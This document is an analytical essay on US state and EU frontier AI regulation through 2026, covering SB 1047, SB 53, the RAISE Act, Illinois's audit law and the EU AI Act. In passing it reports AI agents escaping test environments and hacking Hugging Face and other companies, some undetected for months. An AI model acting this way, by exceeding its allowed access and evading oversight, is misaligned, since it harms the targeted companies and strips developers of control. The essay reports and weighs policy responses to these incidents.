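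These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53.

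The AI Act comes closest to the kind of law described in the necessity claim. It imposes duties that developers cannot rewrite, covers every rival that sells in Europe, and carries penalties large enough to matter. It also partly answers Steven Koonin's objection that developers can escape regulation by moving abroad. American developers were already outside Europe, but the Commission gained power over them because they wanted European customers.

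That power is weaker over models a company has not released. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The exemption could matter a great deal, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running mostly on an unreleased model. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. No fine on a frontier developer under the new powers is publicly known. A developer can also avoid some of the Act's duties by keeping a model out of Europe while continuing to use it in California.

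## Competing readings of the record

By December 2026, three states had enacted frontier AI laws and Congress had enacted none. Governors had blocked or rewritten both of the state bills that would have banned dangerous releases. Some people conclude from these facts that Americans cannot get binding regulation, and others that Americans are getting it quickly. Others think legislators were right to begin with disclosure, and still others think the strict bills deserved to fail.

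### The case that strong regulation is unavailable

Pessimists argue that strong measures failed and only weak ones passed. The San Francisco Public Press has documented this most thoroughly, tracing how California's late cuts to SB 53 reappeared in New York. It calculated that the industry-friendly provisions in the amended RAISE Act match California's wording by about 95 per cent. Copying only 12 lines was enough to remove most of New York's early warnings. Senator Andrew Gounardes's office said he had deliberately written the original bill to require companies to report any theft of model weights. He gave up this requirement in negotiations with Governor Hochul, whose office insisted on California's approach.

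Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 1047's release ban, audits and regulatory board as "politically rejected". It concludes that SB 53 only makes companies disclose their intentions, which is not enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

Popularity did not save the stricter bills either. The Public Press cites polls in which 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent of Americans wanted mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if AI advances more slowly. But a governor may fear a few well-funded opponents more than a large majority with mild opinions.

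The best reply to the pessimists is that Illinois enacted one of the strong duties, independent audits, in 2026, after legislators in California and New York had removed it from their bills in 2025. Most of the pessimists' evidence also predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments and OpenAI asked California for a stricter law. Two governors refused to ban dangerous releases, but a third might agree to a ban, and the first two might decide differently today.

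### The case that regulation is growing

Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act with Gounardes, took the optimistic view even after Hochul rewrote the bill. He told City & State that the sponsors had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety" (*Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). Bores was running for Congress and had reason to call the deal a victory. But Hochul's opening text was almost identical to SB 53, and legislators did win changes to it. They restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and required developers to explain in detail how they will "handle" risks, where Hochul's text had said "approach".

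Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, a little over nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. The law includes the country's first requirement for yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Carson, 2026). TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which the House passed 110 to 0, according to the Daily Herald.

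California acted again that September, when Newsom signed SB 813, which lets a state agency certify private organizations to evaluate AI systems, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state. On September 18 he ordered officials to study a "kill switch", auditors stationed inside the large developers' labs, and a broader definition of reportable incidents. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

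The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, go beyond SB 1047 in some respects. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, whereas SB 53 lets each company write its own. Independent testers would check models during training as well as before release. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to ask a court to stop a dangerous model. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor.

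Optimists can also point to the election of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, to Nancy Pelosi's former seat in Congress. He wants a powerful federal regulator, mandatory audits and a kill switch, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). But he is only "cautiously optimistic" about Congress. His campaign also received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group that gets substantial funding from Anthropic, so his win is weak evidence that a candidate can regulate AI without help from any part of the industry.

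The proposals have become much stricter while the laws have become only slightly stricter, which weakens the optimistic view. New York added registration and an office that can write rules, and Illinois added audits. But the Illinois audits do not start until 2028, and NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a certified evaluator. Newsom published his recommendations eleven weeks after the legislature finished its work for the year, and he leaves office in January 2027, so other people will have to enact them.

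### The case for disclosure first

Some supporters of SB 53 say it was never meant to control the danger by itself. Ziosi and colleagues give the fullest defense in a Carnegie study, where they treat the law as a way to learn what to regulate.

They start from the fact that the companies hold much of the technical expertise legislators would need to write good detailed rules. They would therefore let companies design their own precautions, require them to disclose the supporting evidence, and give government the means to check. They say legislators could then write firmer rules with better information, and they call SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the last.

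There is good evidence that some people planned it this way. Bommasani and colleagues recommended disclosure with outside verification three months before SB 53 passed. Senator Scott Wiener said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the disclosure duties he added in July 2025 drew on those recommendations. The order of events in California is also consistent with such a plan. Newsom asked for evidence in 2024, signed a disclosure law in 2025 and proposed mandatory standards in 2026.

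However, industry pressure explains the final text better than a plan to gather evidence does. In September 2025, the legislature cut the audits and early-warning reports, which would have given the state some of its most useful evidence. A legislature interested mainly in learning could have reduced the fines and kept the reports.

Most of the evidence that alarmed officials in 2026 did not come from SB 53 either. OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face voluntarily, and the attorney general needed an investigation to learn how often the company had lost control of its agents. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom justified a review of the law by citing AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and people's apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. He cited no report filed under SB 53.

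Starting with disclosure may still be good advice, but its defenders need to say how much evidence would justify a stricter rule, because without such a standard a legislature can always ask for another year of reports.

### The case that the strict bills deserved to fail

Opponents of strict regulation have two main arguments, one about timing and one about who would hold the power.

Newsom made the argument about timing when he vetoed SB 1047 for lack of an empirical basis. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, made the same argument in a 2025 letter to Hochul, writing that the RAISE Act lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* quotes the letter. If the opponents were right, delay did little harm and gave legislators time to see what the real problems were. None of the agent break-ins reported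 in 2026 is known to have caused close to the $500 million in damage that SB 1047 treated as a critical harm. The 2026 recommendations deal directly with recursive self-improvement, for which SB 1047 had no specific rule.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the argument about power. It accepts that politics can distort almost any regulation, but holds that the danger is especially great when a central authority regulates a general-purpose technology. An office that controls which models people may use has leverage over nearly every business and could favor particular companies or opinions. The paper attributes much of the problem to government's monopoly on regulation, and questions why people who value competition everywhere else do not want it in regulation. SB 813 resembles a mild version of this competition, since it allows several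 private organizations to offer evaluations.

The worry about a central regulator is serious, but it applies poorly to the bills that governors stopped. Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act would have required a license, and under both, a judge would have decided whether a developer had broken the law. The worry applies better to the FRONTIER Act, which would let one cabinet secretary suspend a model, and to a ban on superintelligence.

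The argument that it was too early to regulate looks weaker in hindsight. Within about a year of the Chamber of Progress letter, Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, was calling for a state shutdown power. This does not prove that he was wrong in 2024, since a rule can be premature one year and sensible two years later. But SB 1047 would have required companies to test their models and report loss of control from 2025, so the veto also delayed the evidence he wanted. Because neither bill's strict duties were ever enforced, nobody can measure the harm to innovation that opponents predicted or show that the bills would have prevented an incident.

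### Whether only weak bills pass

A popular explanation for the whole record is that a frontier AI bill passes only if it is weak. This is circular if people call a bill weak because it passed, so the explanation needs a definition of "weak" that does not depend on the outcome. A reasonable definition is that a bill is weak if the only safety precautions it would enforce are those a company chose for itself.

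By that definition, all three state laws are weak. Even the Illinois auditors will check only whether a company has kept its own promises. No state has put into lasting effect a rule that forbids developers from releasing unsafe models.

Weak bills have not always passed, though. The two AI bills that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in 2024 were milder than SB 1047, but neither received a full Senate vote.

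Whether a bill becomes law may depend more on whether the largest developers accept it than on how strict it is. OpenAI, Meta and Google all raised objections to SB 1047, while Anthropic gave it cautious support. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, and OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Other companies and trade groups still fought it, but without their most relevant allies. Legislators may therefore be able to impose stricter duties on a divided industry than on a united one, even if every company has a limit to what it will accept.

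The two explanations are hard to separate because companies accept weak bills more readily. Their support also varies with the forum. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that in late September 2026, while Newsom was deciding on the last of the year's AI bills, executives of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed self-regulation over government oversight.

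### Where the bills were stopped

In the states, legislators were willing to pass strict bills and governors were not willing to sign them as they stood.

| Measure | Votes in the legislature | Who stopped or softened it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | 48–16 and 30–9 | Governor, after passage | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California | 59 in favor in the Assembly, 29–8 in the Senate | Legislators, before the final votes | Signed |
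| RAISE Act, New York | Near-unanimous in the Senate | Governor, after passage | Signed, then replaced |
| SB 315, Illinois | 110–0 and 52–5 | Nobody, so far as is publicly known | Signed with audits |
| Federal frontier bills | No floor votes | Committees and party leaders | None enacted |

The votes probably exaggerate how strongly legislators felt, because it is easy to support a popular bill when the governor will have to deal with the companies' objections. New York's Senate passed the original RAISE Act almost unanimously in June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. In January 2026 the Senate approved the much weaker replacement 58 to 1. Senators who would vote for either text were evidently not the obstacle to the original bill, but they were not determined to keep its release ban either.

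A governor can also influence a bill without acting on it. Wiener and his colleagues narrowed SB 53 themselves, a year after Newsom vetoed Wiener's previous bill. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how many cuts they made to satisfy the governor and how many to satisfy companies directly. The Public Press asked Wiener for documents about his industry contacts and received no response, and legislative officials declined to release any.

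Several people in Congress can stop a bill before it reaches the president. A committee chair can decline to schedule it, a party leader can keep it off the floor, and 41 senators can block it. They often leave no record of their opposition. With so many ways to stop a bill, strict federal law is harder to pass than strict state law, and Congress is slower to change its mind than a single governor. California's governor vetoed a bill that included a kill switch, then put one on his own agenda two years later.

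### What made governors and Congress hesitate

Lobbying is the most common explanation, and it clearly affected the texts. But the amount of lobbying is a poor guide to the result, and access to the governor mattered more. California's legislature passed SB 1047 even though opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a tally cited by Pluribus News. In New York, Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act, although 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received supported it, by the Public Press's count.

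Both sides had that access. Bores co-hosted an event in October 2025 that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's reelection, while the investor Ron Conway and the trade association Tech:NYC, which wanted the bill changed, held their own fundraisers. Sources told The American Prospect that she had left the bill on her desk for months to get as much as possible from both sides. The lobbyists did not simply dictate her terms. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites sources who said her changes went further than Tech:NYC had sought, although a representative of the group had publicly said it wanted a bill closer to California's.

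Party control helps explain which states have acted and why federal bills needed a compromise on preemption. It cannot explain the differences among the three states, because Democrats held the governorship and both houses in all of them. It also cannot explain why the same governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

Fear of losing the industry should be strongest in California, which by Newsom's count has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* suggests that their presence made him more cautious. Illinois, where no leading frontier developer is based, passed the only law with mandatory audits. But none is based in New York either, and Hochul still removed the release ban. Fear of driving companies away may have influenced California without influencing every state.

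The threat of federal preemption explains even less of the 2024 veto, because Trump was not yet in office and Congress had not proposed the moratorium, but it probably affected the later laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that Hochul proposed copying SB 53 just as Trump was preparing his order against state AI laws. Industry lobbyists in Illinois also encouraged legislators to aim for a "de facto" national standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The threat seems to have made the laws more alike, but it did not stop Illinois from adding audits.

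Incidents are the most likely explanation for Newsom's change of direction, since he cited them in his September order. The attack on Hugging Face cannot explain Illinois's law, however, because Pritzker signed the law two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Its sponsors had earlier events in mind. Representative Daniel Didech mentioned an AI-inspired mass shooting, an attack on a water utility, and an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly because it could be used as a cyberweapon.

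People who study regulation have long observed that accidents create openings for new rules, and some now apply the idea to AI. In IAPP's *AI risks are here*, a speaker named MacDougall says "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". Timing, public pressure, press coverage and the way several shocks combine also matter. This fits 2026, when a series of break-ins with modest damage had more political effect than years of warnings about catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post, predicts that restrictions which look politically impossible "may become discussable only after a concrete incident". By December 2026 state and federal politicians were seriously discussing shutdown powers, but nobody had enacted any.

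### How much so few cases can support

The three state laws are closer to one success and two adaptations of it than to three separate successes. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes an "overwhelming convergence" between those two states' laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in all three as nearly identical, apart from the audits. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53, Hochul would have had no California law to copy, and Illinois might have written a different bill or none.

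The failures are also related. Wiener wrote both California bills, New York's sponsors wrote a release ban much like his, and many of the same companies and investors lobbied in each state. All of this happened in less than two and a half years. The second governor to face a release ban already knew what the first had done, so her decision is not independent evidence of whether governors will accept one.

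The record shows that large legislatures can pass a ban on dangerous releases and that a state can require audits over a trade association's objections, since one example is enough to prove that something is possible. The record cannot show that a governor would never sign a release ban, or provide a basis for estimating how likely the next bill is to pass.

The record is also too small to rank the causes. Between Newsom's veto and his recommendations of November 2026, the models became more capable, agents attacked real companies, OpenAI changed its position, Trump replaced Biden, and Newsom approached the end of his term. Any of these might have moved him, and no other governor went through the other changes without the attacks. The record also omits bills that legislators never introduced because they expected to lose.

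Two decisions will provide better evidence. California's next governor and legislature must decide whether to adopt a safety standard that companies cannot write for themselves. If they adopt one, pessimists would have to revise their view. In Illinois, companies have until the audits begin in 2028 to seek changes to them. If legislators weaken the audits before then, optimists will lose their best example of a law that became stricter.
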